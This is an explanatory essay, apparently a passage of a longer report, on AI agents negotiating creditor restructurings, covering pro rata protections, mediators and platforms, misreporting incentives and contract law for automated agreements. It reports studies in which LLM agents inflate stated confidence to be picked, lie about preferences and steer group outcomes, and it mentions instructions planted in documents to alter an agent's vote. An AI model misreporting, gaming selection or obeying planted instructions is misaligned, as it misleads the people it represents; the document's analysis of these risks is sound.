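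A small gap in a clause's wording can also leave creditors unprotected. In a dispute described in Cleary Gottlieb's *LME Litigation Review*, some lenders to a bankrupt company converted their old loans into a new, higher-ranking loan (a roll-up). The excluded lenders said this violated their right to share payments pro rata. In May 2026 a bankruptcy court dismissed part of the complaint, reasoning that swapping one loan for another without cash is not a payment, though later cash payments on the new loan might still breach the clause. A useful clause would cover exchanges as well as payments.

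An open right to join is simpler. Every creditor of the same rank gets the same offer simultaneously and has enough time to consider it. C needs more than a weekend, even if the agents for A and B need only a minute. A and B could comply with this and still shut C out by making the better terms conditional on lending more. If the firm needs 10 of new money, C's fair share is 2, which a supplier short of cash doesn't have. The right therefore has to let C exchange its old claim without lending, or sell its place in the new loan to someone who can lend.

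A pro rata benchmark exposes most of these tricks. It divides everything each creditor receives, including fees, by that creditor's claim. If A and B offer every creditor "the same 65.5 cents" but also take a fee of 4.5 for arranging the deal, the benchmark shows that they recover a larger share of their claims than the other creditors do.

| | From the plan | From the fee | Total | Cents on the dollar |
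|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 52.4 | 4.5 | 56.9 | 71.1 |
| C | 13.1 | 0 | 13.1 | 65.5 |

C is 0.9 short of its 14. The gap is easy to see here because everything is paid in cash. With notes or shares, A and B can hide it in the valuation, so the calculation should use the same price for the same security whoever receives it. A and B may also have earned part of the fee by doing work or taking a risk that C didn't share. An outside quote for that work would show how much of the fee they earned.

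The participants could also agree on minimum standards for agents. A sensible test would give C's agent a fair alternative of 14 and a counterpart that repeats an offer of 9 in twenty different ways. The agent fails if it lowers its demand without learning anything new about the firm. A failing agent may be fixable, since Wang and colleagues improved their debt-collection agent's overall score by nearly 10% by adding one program that planned the negotiation and another that judged each move before the agent made it. But a minimum standard won't make C's agent as good as A's, and a vendor can train its agent to pass the test. The rules should also let a creditor use a person instead, because otherwise the standard becomes a way to keep small creditors out.

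A lopsided offer should automatically trigger human review. C's owner might ask to see any proposal that gives another creditor of the same rank at least 2 cents on the dollar more than C, which would flag the offer in the table. The reviewer should see the benchmark before reading the agent's explanation, because the people in *Project Deal* judged worse deals to be fair.

C is most at risk from an offer it never receives. If A and B are arranging an uptier, C's agent will have nothing to flag, so a person should also be brought in when no offers arrive. Other signs may come from the firm, which may ask for a "technical" change to the definition of a purchase, try to lower a voting threshold, or issue new notes to a friendly holder. When any of these signs appears, C's agent should contact B within the hour, since B also does better in a deal with C than in one with A.

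If C keeps getting poor offers, its owner can swap agents to find out whether the problem is C's agent or its position. A tester can rerun the talks in the same way as the loan bids, first with C's usual agent and then with A's model, using C's file and instructions both times. If C averages 11 with its usual agent and 13 with A's model, the agent accounts for about 2 of the 3 points C was short. If C gets 11 with either model, a third model probably won't help, and C's owner should first have someone else rewrite the brief. If that changes nothing, the money is better spent on a lawyer who can read the loan agreement.

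## Choosing between direct bargaining, a neutral mediator and a shared platform

C's agent could bargain directly with A's. Alternatively, the three creditors could each talk in confidence to a neutral mediator, human or AI, that proposes terms to all of them. Or they could join a shared platform, where the same software values all their claims, relays their messages and perhaps drafts the deal.

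| Forum | Who sees a creditor's private facts | Who proposes terms | Who can walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | Its own side, unless the agent leaks them | Any creditor, or the firm | Anyone, and any two can deal without the third |
| Neutral mediator | The mediator, in confidence | Mainly the mediator | Anyone, until they sign |
| Shared platform | Whoever runs the platform, and perhaps the makers of its tools | The parties or the software, under the platform's rules | Anyone before joining; afterwards it depends on the contract |

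A mediator can use facts that C would never tell A, such as its need for cash by March. That helps only if C tells the mediator the truth, and C often has a reason not to.

### How the Bank of England kept lenders talking

The London Approach, with its standstill and lead bank, combined direct bargaining with a mediator. In his 1992 speech *The London Approach*, Pen Kent, a Bank of England director, said the lead bank had to give every lender the fullest information possible, often with help from a steering committee. The banks then looked for a rescue they could all accept, because a workout usually needed every bank's agreement.

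*The London Approach and trading in distressed debt* (Smith, 1996) describes a norm that lenders share the burden equitably. Whoever lent new money to keep the company going was repaid first.

The Bank of England had no legal power to impose any of this. It offered itself as an honest broker to any lender who asked, and took an active part in about 160 workouts during the recession of the early 1990s. Kent also described a quieter pressure among the banks, since one that wrecked a workout could expect less help from the others when it needed them. Smith said lenders used the system because it worked and seemed fair. Armour and Deakin (2000), in *Norms In Private Insolvency Procedures*, thought the Bank's pressure may have been critical in starting these norms. If so, a new forum can't count on fairness norms appearing just because its rules recommend them.

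Debt trading made the system harder to run. If a bank sold its loan in the middle of the talks, the buyer might want to reopen points the others had settled. Smith said no workout had yet failed for this reason, but several had come close. Kent had suggested a closed season for trading at sensitive times, but by March 1994 the banks had firmly rejected the idea, as he reported in another speech published by the Bank of England.

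In *Debt Workouts for Corporates, Banks and Countries* (2001), Clementi, then the Bank's deputy governor, said the Bank now mediated less often because the economy was steadier. The decline therefore doesn't by itself show that the method had stopped working. But he also warned that loan trading and credit derivatives could make creditors harder to identify and organise, which is close to Eidenmüller and Mayer's explanation.

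### A platform to replace it

Eidenmüller and Mayer want to revive the London Approach in software. Their Corporate Restructuring Machine would be a private online platform with tools for valuing companies and claims, predicting what a bankruptcy court would do, and assessing whether a plan is feasible. It could show the parties whether a proposed term is usual in the market. It would also offer mediation and arbitration, possibly run by AI.

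Joining the platform would be voluntary. A company could commit to it in its charter or loan contracts, or its creditors could sign up once the company is in financial trouble. Creditors could make their entry conditional on holders of enough debt joining too. Those who join early would pay lower fees and get better terms in the restructuring, to discourage waiting for others to join first.

A commitment in the loan contract to use the shared platform would fix one weakness of the London Approach. Anyone who later bought the loan would normally be bound by that commitment, whereas a fund that bought a British bank's loan in 1995 faced little more than an expectation that it would cooperate.

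The early-joiner discount reduces what creditors like C receive. Suppose the deal reserves 2 of the 70 for creditors who committed when they first lent. A and B qualify, but C's invoices don't mention any platform, so C joins late and gets a fifth of the remaining 68, or 13.6 instead of 14. C never had a chance to earn the discount, though it might accept the smaller payment if early commitments start the talks before the firm spends much of its cash.

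### Whether a platform would stay neutral

Eidenmüller and Mayer doubt that anyone will build a platform that favours debtors or creditors. When a company borrows, it and its lender both benefit from keeping the cost of credit low. If the platform named in the contract favours debtors, the lender will charge more interest to make up for it. Nobody therefore gains from a bias in the long run, and users will move to unbiased platforms.

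This depends on someone noticing the bias and charging for it. A can do that when it negotiates a loan, but C won't raise the price of its goods because of a clause in A's loan agreement, which it has probably never seen. The argument also concerns bias between the company and its creditors as a group. A platform could be fair to the company and still move 3 from C to A.

Their own article gives a stronger reason for doubt. They write that a major investor might build its own platform and require all transactions to go through it, and that others might accept this to get access to its money. They also expect the market to settle on a few platforms, partly because of market power. If A owned the platform and the firm needed A's money, C would have to join on A's terms or stay out, and competition from better platforms wouldn't help C.

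A could rig the process subtly, for example by picking a valuation method that suits whoever receives the new shares, or by making C use an agent the platform supplies. Shahidi and colleagues expect that platforms' decisions to admit or exclude rival agents will affect how the gains are divided. An owner that bargains on its own platform could also read C's file or steer the bids, which are the leak and collusion risks described earlier.

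The prediction looks plausible for large lenders and borrowers, who can compare platforms before a loan is made. The predicted outcome would give little protection to suppliers, employees and other creditors who never negotiated over which platform to use.

Holdouts are a separate problem, because a voluntary platform can't bind a creditor who stays outside it. If A and B make a deal on the platform and pay C in full, C still gets 20. Eidenmüller and Mayer expect reputation to discourage this, since an investor who holds out in one deal risks exclusion from the next. Kent made the same argument, and it may well work on A, but C is a supplier that will probably never take part in another restructuring. Eidenmüller and Mayer accept that creditors will still need Chapter 11 or something like it as a backup.

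### What AI mediators have done so far

The most encouraging experiment is in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, which Russell Yang and Julian Nyarko of Stanford published on 1 December 2026. They had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain from a geography teacher, who had bought it by mistake, to a small business owner. After some of the pairs had agreed a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it.

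Both people accepted the model's proposed changes to their finished deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The model left the price alone in 73 of the 75 and mostly added terms about when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 out of 7 in pairs with the model and 4.90 in pairs without it. Earlier software for improving finished deals did much worse. In one large test, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement ended up with a better agreement.

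Before the price is settled, a buyer hides an urgent deadline because the seller could use it to raise the price. Afterwards, the buyer can mention the deadline safely and may discover that the seller also wants a quick sale.

C could use the same order for the trade described earlier, in which A buys C's three-year notes for cash. Once A and B are bound to give C the notes, C can tell a mediator about the payroll, and the mediator can suggest the sale. A may still use C's hurry to push the price down, but it can't take away the notes. This works only if the first deal binds A and B. Restructuring deals often wait weeks for signatures or a court's approval, and if A can still back out during that time, C has revealed its secret too soon.

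Yang and Nyarko tested one invented sale, with a bonus of at most $3. They told participants that they weren't competing with each other for the bonus, whereas creditors in the same dispute usually are competing. The study measured how satisfied people felt rather than how much they gained. The pairs without the model had no comparable interview, so some of the effect may come from the extra attention the other pairs received.

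Other research suggests that AI mediators are good at finding trade-offs. In buyer-seller disputes, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) found that AI mediators suggested trade-offs far more than human mediators did, with an average score of 0.38 against 0.07. Sellers also did better with the AI when there was more to gain from trade-offs.

There is less evidence about disputes with more than two parties. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine collects the private opinions of a group's members and drafts a statement they can all support. Participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's, but they were discussing political questions and had no money to divide.

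*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) added an AI mediator to business and policy negotiations between several parties, all played by language models. When the parties took firm positions, agreement rose by 10.65% with a mediator designed to spot problems such as distrust and misunderstanding, and by 7.01% with a generic one. Another language model scored the agreement from what the parties said. Such a score could rise because A raised its offer to C to 14, or because C gave in at 9.

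*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators with real people in groups of three. In one task, participants had to form a team and divide real money under rules that gave them unequal bargaining power and ruled out an even split. Groups reached a valid division 84.6% of the time with a facilitator that followed instructions written by the researchers, and 76.8% of the time with one that had built its own rulebook from earlier conversations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the tasks, the second facilitator said less and participants reported less friction.

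The study compared two facilitators with each other, so it can't show whether either was better than having no facilitator. In the earlier live trials it summarizes, AI facilitators rarely improved consensus and they quietly steered outcomes, yet people still liked having them. For C's owner, then, a pleasant conversation with the mediator isn't evidence that the proposal is fair.

In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), simulated coalitions reached compromises in fewer rounds with an AI mediator. The paper left the possibility of misreported preferences to future work. In a later version, the mediator already has every party's preferences, but a mediator between creditors has to ask for them, and the creditors could misreport them.

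### Why C would mislead a neutral mediator

Suppose all three creditors expect liquidation if the talks fail, so their true walk-away points are 18, 14 and 8. The mediator asks each creditor for its figure in private. It then proposes to pay each one the figure it gave and divide the rest of the 70 in proportion to their claims.

If everyone is honest, 30 is left over and C gets 8 + 6 = 14, the same as under equal treatment. If C says 12 instead, only 26 is left over, but C gets 12 + 5.2 = 17.2. C gains 0.8 for each 1 it adds to its figure, because A and B bear four fifths of the reduction in what is left to share.

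| Walk-away points reported by A, B and C | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 14 and 8 (all true) | 31.5 | 24.5 | 14 |
| 18, 14 and 12 (C overstates) | 29.7 | 23.1 | 17.2 |
| 23, 19 and 13 (each adds 5) | 29.75 | 24.25 | 16 |
| 30, 25 and 16 (total 71, so no deal) | 18 | 14 | 8 |

The mediator in this example is neutral and leaks nothing. C gains because the proposal depends on a number that only C knows. In the last row, the mediator concludes that no deal is possible and the firm liquidates, although a surplus of 30 was available.

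C may overstate even if it knows this could happen. Suppose it thinks the total of A's and B's figures is equally likely to be anything from 44 to 60. If C honestly reports 8, there is always a deal and C gets 10 on average. If it reports 16, the talks fail three times in eight, but C still averages 13.6.

Better rules can reduce this problem but can't always remove it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the main result in 1983, for one buyer and one seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them. The two values are independent, and neither party can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Both care only about their expected gain, both are free to refuse, and no outsider puts in money. Under those conditions, no mediator or set of rules can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

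A sale of C's claim to A shows how this happens. Suppose the claim could be worth anything from 8 to 20 to either of them, with every value equally likely. A mediator asks C for a price and A for a bid, and if the bid is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the standard solution, if C values its claim at 9, it asks for about 11.7. If A values the claim at 14, it bids 13, and they trade at about 12.3. But if A values it at 11, it bids 11 and there is no sale, even though both would have gained from a price of 10.

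With these values, trades happen only when A's value exceeds C's by at least 3. The missed trades are the less valuable ones, so the parties still collect about 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would achieve more on average.

The theorem is less discouraging for the restructuring as a whole, where everyone may know that a deal is worthwhile. Even if each creditor could count on 60 cents on the dollar in Chapter 11, their walk-away points would be 27, 21 and 12. A mediator can propose 70 cents on the dollar, which gives them 31.5, 24.5 and 14. It doesn't need to ask for anyone's walk-away point, so no creditor gains by inflating one. C could still refuse in the hope that A and B will pay it 20. If the firm's value drops to about 60, the mediator can no longer be sure that its proposal beats every creditor's alternative.

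Relaxing the theorem's other conditions can help too. Chapter 11 binds creditors who are outvoted, so they are no longer free to refuse. A mediator can also check some of what it hears, for example by estimating liquidation value from the firm's accounts. C can then exaggerate only about things the accounts don't show, such as how badly it needs cash.

### Whether AI agents exaggerate

Experiments give only limited support for the idea that an AI agent might be more honest than its principal. The 2026 study *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* tested agents that reported their confidence in an answer to a central program, which picked the most confident ones. When agents were rewarded only for being picked, they raised their stated confidence by 0.218 compared with a neutral request. Almost 96% of those that could cross the cutoff for being picked by raising their stated confidence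 did so. Rewarding accuracy as well cut the increase to 0.070, but about half of the agents that could cross the cutoff this way still did.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that ranked the partners they wanted. Agents often lied about their preferences and gained at others' expense under a simple system that rewards misreporting, but their lies frequently left them worse off under a more complicated one. A mediator with elaborate rules might therefore receive false figures that harm the creditors who gave them.

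*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models that advised someone whose interests differed from theirs. By default, the models tended to state the truth plus a fixed amount equal to their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. But reporting this way was also more profitable than being vague, so the experiment can't show how the models would behave if vagueness were more profitable.

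Subtracting a standard amount would also punish honest creditors. Suppose A and B each overstate by 4, and the mediator takes 4 off every figure. If C honestly reports a walk-away point of 8, the mediator treats it as 4 and proposes to pay C 10.8 instead of 14. C's owner would learn to exaggerate next time.

Shahidi and colleagues argue that new kinds of market will become practical because AI agents make it easier to find out what people want. Asking three creditors a hundred questions each now takes almost no effort, but that doesn't give C any more reason to answer truthfully.

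### Which forum to use

Direct bargaining is enough when there are few creditors, the payment is in cash and everyone can check the firm's value. It costs the least, and no new party learns C's secrets. It becomes dangerous when any two creditors can shut out the third, because the fastest agent then has an advantage. In that case the creditors can agree, as the London banks did, to a standstill in which nobody signs a side deal, or they can ask a mediator to send everyone the same proposal at the same time.

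A mediator is most useful when creditors want different things. If C wants cash, B wants to keep lending to the firm and A wants equity, a mediator that knows these preferences can find a deal that suits everyone. The Stanford experiment and the arithmetic of misreporting both suggest settling how much each creditor gets before looking for such a deal. The creditors should make that split binding, preferably with equal treatment. The mediator can then look for improvements that take effect only if every affected creditor agrees. C could still exaggerate how much it likes the notes, but the worst result would be a missed improvement rather than a liquidation.

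A shared platform makes more sense for a company with hundreds of creditors, where someone has to check claims, explain offers and chase missing votes. It also suits lenders who deal with each other repeatedly, since they can agree on rules before anyone knows who will be in the minority. With three creditors, a platform adds little that a mediator couldn't. C should be wary of joining a platform that A owns, unless C can bring its own agent and the rules guarantee equal treatment.

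### What to ask a mediator

C's owner should first ask who pays the mediator. A will take part in other restructurings and C won't, so a mediator that A chose has a reason to favor A. The company usually paid the costs of a London workout, and Kent complained that banks were careless about advisers' fees when somebody else paid them. If the firm pays a mediator 0.5, the money comes out of the 70, and C bears 0.1 of it. That seems a fair price if C can veto the choice of mediator. The fee shouldn't depend on a deal closing, because a mediator paid that way gains by persuading C to accept 9.

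The owner also needs to know what the mediator stores and who can read it. The record of C's interview may include its payroll date and the lowest price it would take for its notes. Before the interview, the mediator should commit to how it will handle that record if C walks out or if A hires the same mediator for another case. Deleting everything on the last day would protect C's secrets but make it impossible to investigate the proposal later. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy for a fixed period instead.

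An AI mediator's proposals should be replayable, which requires saving the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it received. A neutral tester can then raise C's reported walk-away point from 9 to 12, leave everything else unchanged, and run the mediation again. If C's payment rises by 2.4, as it would under the surplus-splitting rule, every creditor has a strong reason to exaggerate its walk-away point. If the payment doesn't change, C can report that figure honestly without losing money.

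The tester can also swap the descriptions, so that the claim of 45 belongs to a small supplier and the claim of 20 to a large fund. If the supplier now gets fewer cents on the dollar than the fund, the mediator is responding to who the creditors are rather than what the firm owes them.

The facilitator in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* offers another way to audit a mediator. It follows 53 written rules and cites them when it makes decisions, so a lawyer could read the rules and object to a bad one before the talks begin. But the researchers haven't validated it for high-stakes disputes. A model may also cite a rule that wasn't the real reason for its decision, whereas a replay shows what the mediator does when the facts change.

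## Approving the deal, recording how it was made and undoing it if it went wrong

C's agent could accept or refuse an offer a second after it arrives, so C's owner has to settle before the talks which decisions the agent may make alone.

### What needs a person

A person should make the decisions that are hard to reverse. The agent can exchange drafts, ask questions and make offers that bind nobody until C's owner signs. A mistake at that stage may weaken C's bargaining position, but C can still refuse the deal.

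| Decision | What could go wrong | What waiting costs C |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on a Chapter 11 plan | C accepts worse treatment, or releases claims through the ballot | Very little, since voting usually stays open for weeks |
| Releasing claims | C gives up a lawsuit that nobody has valued | A day or two for a lawyer to read the release |
| Changing the ranking of debts | C's 14 falls to nothing | Possibly a lot, if A and B are about to sign without C |
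| Joining a bloc | The group takes most of C's later decisions | Perhaps an early-joiner discount |

Releases are easy to overlook because they often come near the end of long documents. Some Chapter 11 ballots include a box that creditors must tick to keep their claims against third parties, such as the firm's directors. In the Purdue Pharma case in 2024, the Supreme Court barred plans from imposing such releases on creditors who don't consent. Courts have since disagreed about whether leaving the box blank counts as consent. An agent that only votes for or against the plan could accidentally give up its creditor's right to sue.

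Taking time to check a deal before approving it usually costs little. Suppose the restructured firm loses 0.1 in value each day, of which C bears 0.02. A mistake that left C with 9 instead of 14 would cost it 5, so a day of checking is worthwhile for C if the chance of catching such a mistake is more than 0.4%.

Waiting costs much more when the creditors are racing to form a majority. In the earlier example, C's average recovery fell from 13.3 to 10 when A and B closed first half of the time. A delay that costs 3.3 makes sense only if the check has at least about a two-in-three chance of preventing a loss of 5. C's owner can avoid the delay by approving an offer in advance, for example by signing the equal-treatment pact with B described earlier and leaving the agent to decide only when to send it.

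Requiring C's owner to approve the deal also affects how A bargains. If A expects the owner to demand another 0.5 after the agents have agreed, A's agent will hold back 0.5 from the start. The owner should therefore only accept or refuse the agreed terms and leave any counter-offer to the agent. But requiring approval also protects C, because A can't pressure C's agent into signing by midnight if the agent has no power to sign.

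### When an agent's acceptance binds its principal

American law already allows software to make contracts. Every state except New York has adopted some version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which is typical, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. New York law governs many large loans, but even there the federal E-SIGN Act prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because software formed it. The software's action must still be legally attributable to the party it would bind.

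That leaves open whether C agreed to a particular deal. With a human representative, a court would look at actual authority, which is what C told the representative it could do, and apparent authority, which is what C led the other side reasonably to believe the representative could do. If C's owner privately forbids any deal below 9 but tells A that "our agent can settle this", and the agent accepts 8.5, A has a good argument that C is bound.

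Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* similarly treats the main question as whether the agent stayed within the "decision envelope" its principal had delegated. That envelope can be very wide. According to iProfesional, the founder of ClawBank gave its contract-signing agents a single objective, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. With an objective that broad, it would be hard to argue afterwards that the price was unauthorised.

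Apparent authority has limits. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media story about a customer who spent an hour talking a small British shop's chatbot into an 80% discount. The shop cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the story doesn't mention a court case. A customer who needs an hour to get a discount from a chatbot probably has reason to doubt that the shop approved it. Twenty rounds of pressure on C's agent would be easier for A to defend, because C sent the agent to bargain.

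Courts may treat software as a tool, like a fax machine, rather than as a representative. The software would then have no authority to exceed, so C's private limit would matter even less. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* takes roughly this approach. It was written by UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, and has legal force only where a country enacts it. It attributes an automated system's action to whoever used the system for that purpose, unless the parties agree otherwise. Under this rule, C couldn't disown an acceptance merely because it was unexpected.

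C's best protection is to tell the other creditors in writing, before the first offer, that nothing binds C until a named person signs. A can't then reasonably rely on a message from C's agent alone. UNCITRAL's guide to the model law confirms that the law allows a contract to require human involvement. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a European Law Institute working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), contains model terms for businesses that may lead to standard wording, though the institute had not approved the draft as of May.

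C's owner can still lose this protection by taking the first payment after learning that the agent accepted without permission. A court will probably treat that as approving the deal.

### A signed mandate and rules for bargaining

Anthropic has explored asking users to sign a document confirming what their agent is to do and the rules it must follow, according to an anonymous person close to the company cited by the Financial Times. The newspaper also cited two anonymous people who described the company's consultations with law firms. Anthropic declined to comment. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, compares the document to a power of attorney. His Swedish account and ifeng's Chinese one, both published on 19 October 2026, rely on the same Financial Times article, so they don't corroborate each other.

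Payment companies have already built something similar for purchases. Mastercard launched a system in June 2026 that ties each agent to a verified principal and to spending limits that software can enforce, according to Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*. A spending limit is much simpler to handle than a creditor's instructions, because a shop gains little by knowing it. C can't let A read a mandate that contains C's walk-away point, so C needs two documents. The first is for the other creditors and names the agent, lists what it may do and states who must sign. The second is for the agent and contains the bargaining instructions.

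Anthropic could take at least one clear rule from law firms. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle, however good the lawyer thinks the offer is. How much consideration an agent owes the other side is less clear. In Anthropic's September book trades, ruthless agents had an advantage of only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Colliander. A norm against ruthlessness would therefore have hurt the employees in those trades very little. It could hurt a creditor more, since C gets 20 instead of 14 if it holds out successfully.

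Colliander also reports that Anthropic's researchers compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that agents may need certification too, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. The test of understanding seems more useful to C, because an agent could pass a general exam without understanding how badly C needs cash.

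### A price 250 times too high

The best-known case about a mistake in contracts made by programs began in April 2017, when Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. As orders ran out, the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

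A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, had set that price at about 10 bitcoin for each ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held by four to one that the contracts were valid and Quoine had no right to cancel them. A party can sometimes escape a contract if it was mistaken about a term and the other side knew. Here both programs had worked as designed, and the customers' mistaken assumption that the exchange would work properly was not about a term.

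The parties didn't know the trades were happening, so the majority looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept a price of 10, and whether he had set it to exploit that. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also have counted. He had chosen the price partly to keep the program running when there were no other orders, but mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority refused to ask what two human traders would have done on seeing the price, because the parties had chosen a system that gave nobody a chance to reject a trade before it went through.

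Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the law could undo such a trade. Any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 evidently did, because it emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed the cancellation because the mistake was easy to correct and reversing it would not affect any third party's rights.

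The majority's method suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, which a language model does not do. The model's developer has also probably never heard of C, so for a negotiating agent, the closest equivalent to B2C2's programmer is probably whoever wrote A's instructions and supervised the talks.

Suppose C's owner approves 14, but the agent sends an acceptance of 1.4. If a person at A notices the error and signs anyway, C has a strong case for undoing the deal. If only A's agent saw the message, A will argue that nobody knew about the error. If C's agent accepts 9.5 because it relied on a bad valuation, C has made a poor bargain and will probably be bound by it.

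An optional article in UNCITRAL's model law would stop A from relying on the acceptance if C couldn't reasonably have expected it and A knew, or should have known, that C didn't expect it. An acceptance at 1.4 probably qualifies, but one at 9.5 is much less likely to, partly because published experiments already show that agents concede too easily. As such evidence accumulates, C will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have expected its agent to do the same. The article also covers interference by outsiders, which could help a creditor whose agent followed an instruction planted in a document.

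### What courts have decided about language models

A court in Hangzhou, China, rejected a claim by a user whom a chatbot had promised about $14,000. The court reasoned that AI can't make a legally recognised expression of intent, so the chatbot's promise was not an offer from its provider. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000* reports that the provider had warned users about inaccurate answers and neither side appealed.

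A similar argument failed for Air Canada in 2024, when a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had relied on wrong information from its chatbot. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) uses the case to show that companies are responsible for what their agents tell people. The two rulings are compatible because Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, while the Hangzhou provider had never asked its model to promise anyone money. A creditor that sends an agent to negotiate seems closer to Air Canada's position.

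The law is also unsettled on whether an agent may use a website through its customer's account. In March 2026 a federal court blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop in customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) advised websites to consider requiring agents to identify themselves. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August, as Goryachev reported. C's owner should check the terms of the firm's document store and voting site before giving the agent a password.

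None of these cases involved an agent that a company had authorised to negotiate a contract.

### What a creditor can still undo

A Chapter 11 vote is the easiest of these decisions to correct. Under Bankruptcy Rule 3018, the court can let a creditor change or withdraw its vote for cause, after notice and a hearing. An agent's mistake in filling in the ballot should be a reasonable cause if C's owner acts quickly. Judges will be more suspicious if C asks to switch just after A has offered it something. The owner should compare the filed ballot with the approved one on the day the agent submits it.

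Once the court confirms the plan, C normally has 14 days to appeal. If the firm has already paid creditors and issued new shares by the time the appeal is heard, the appeal court may refuse to unwind the plan. The court that confirmed the plan can revoke its order only if somebody obtained it by fraud, and a creditor has to ask within 180 days. An honest mistake by C's agent doesn't qualify. If A planted instructions to change C's vote, C could try to prove fraud, but only if somebody reads the log in time to meet the 180-day deadline.

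An out-of-court exchange has no equivalent deadline, but it soon becomes hard to reverse. Before it settles, C can refuse to hand over its old claim and dispute whether there was a contract. Once it has settled, the firm may have cancelled the old debt, and A may have sold its new notes to a fund that knew nothing about the mistake. Even Mance, who would have undone the Quoine trades, thought the rights of such third parties mattered. At that stage a court is more likely to award money than to reverse the exchange. The lenders Serta excluded in 2020 waited six years for their award.

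Money sent by mistake is sometimes easier to recover. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent them almost $900 million, enough to repay the whole loan. Some lenders kept about $500 million. A trial judge ruled that they could keep it, but the Second Circuit reversed the decision in September 2022, partly because the loan wasn't yet due and the lenders should have asked questions. Citibank spent two years in court even though its mistake was very obvious.

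Creditors can agree on a faster way to undo a deal. UNCITRAL's guide mentions trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous trades. A workout could hold all signatures in escrow for 48 hours and let any creditor cancel if the signed terms differ from those it approved, or if the log shows that an instruction was planted for an agent. The right to cancel has to be narrow. Otherwise, if the firm won a valuable contract the next morning, C could cancel to ask for more.

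The rule also has to be in the agreement everyone signs. Quoine had posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the statement wasn't part of its contract with users.

### Who pays for a bad deal

If C can't undo the deal, it will usually bear the loss first. The model law determines whose action the acceptance was, but UNCITRAL's guide leaves any claim C has against its supplier to other law. In practice, that claim depends mostly on the supplier's contract. According to an insurance industry report cited by Goryachev, standard AI contracts limit damages to 12 months of fees. Under that limit, if C pays $2,000 a month, it could recover at most $24,000, even if its agent cost it $5 million by accepting 9 instead of 14.

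C would also struggle to prove the cause. The supplier would point to C's vague instructions, A's skill or the ordinary risks of bargaining. C can replay the talks with a correctly working version of the agent, but if the results range from 9 to 14, a low result in the original talks proves little. Specific failures, such as signing without permission, are much easier to prove because whether they happened is a yes-or-no question.

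C should therefore ask for a higher liability limit for losses from faults the supplier controls, such as a broken approval step, a leak between customers or an unannounced change of model. A supplier is unlikely to guarantee a good bargain at any price C can afford. Goryachev reports that corporate buyers now demand a way to shut the agent off, an audit trail and advance notice of model changes. These terms would probably help C more than a slightly higher limit, because they could prevent the loss.

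C is better protected if its lawyer ran the agent. Lawyers generally can't limit their malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal advice, and they often carry insurance. For a claim of 20, that protection may be worth more than the difference in fees.

If A's side caused the loss by planting instructions or lying about a valuation, C may also have a claim against A, but C will need the messages to prove it.

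### The record to keep

A useful record lets somebody who wasn't there work out what each side knew at each step. It should contain:

- the mandate and every version of the agent's instructions, with dates
- the exact model version, its settings and the tools it could use
- every message, document and offer the agent sent or received, including offers it rejected
- each approval, with the person's name, the time and the exact document that person saw
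- the creditor's claims, shares and default insurance at each date

The agent shouldn't be able to edit any of these records. The system can also store a digital fingerprint of each approved document, which would change if anyone altered a single character. If the fingerprints of the approved and signed versions differ, the signature should fail automatically. Other warning signs are an acceptance with no approval recorded next to it, a gap in the message numbers, and a change of model during the last week of talks.

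C can't assume that its supplier will hand over these records once a dispute starts. UNCITRAL's guide lists operation logs among the information that other laws may require parties to disclose, but acknowledges that a party may not have access to them when an outside company runs the system. The contract should require the supplier to send C a copy of the records every day and to keep the model version available for testing for at least 180 days after confirmation, because nobody can rerun a retired model from its name alone.

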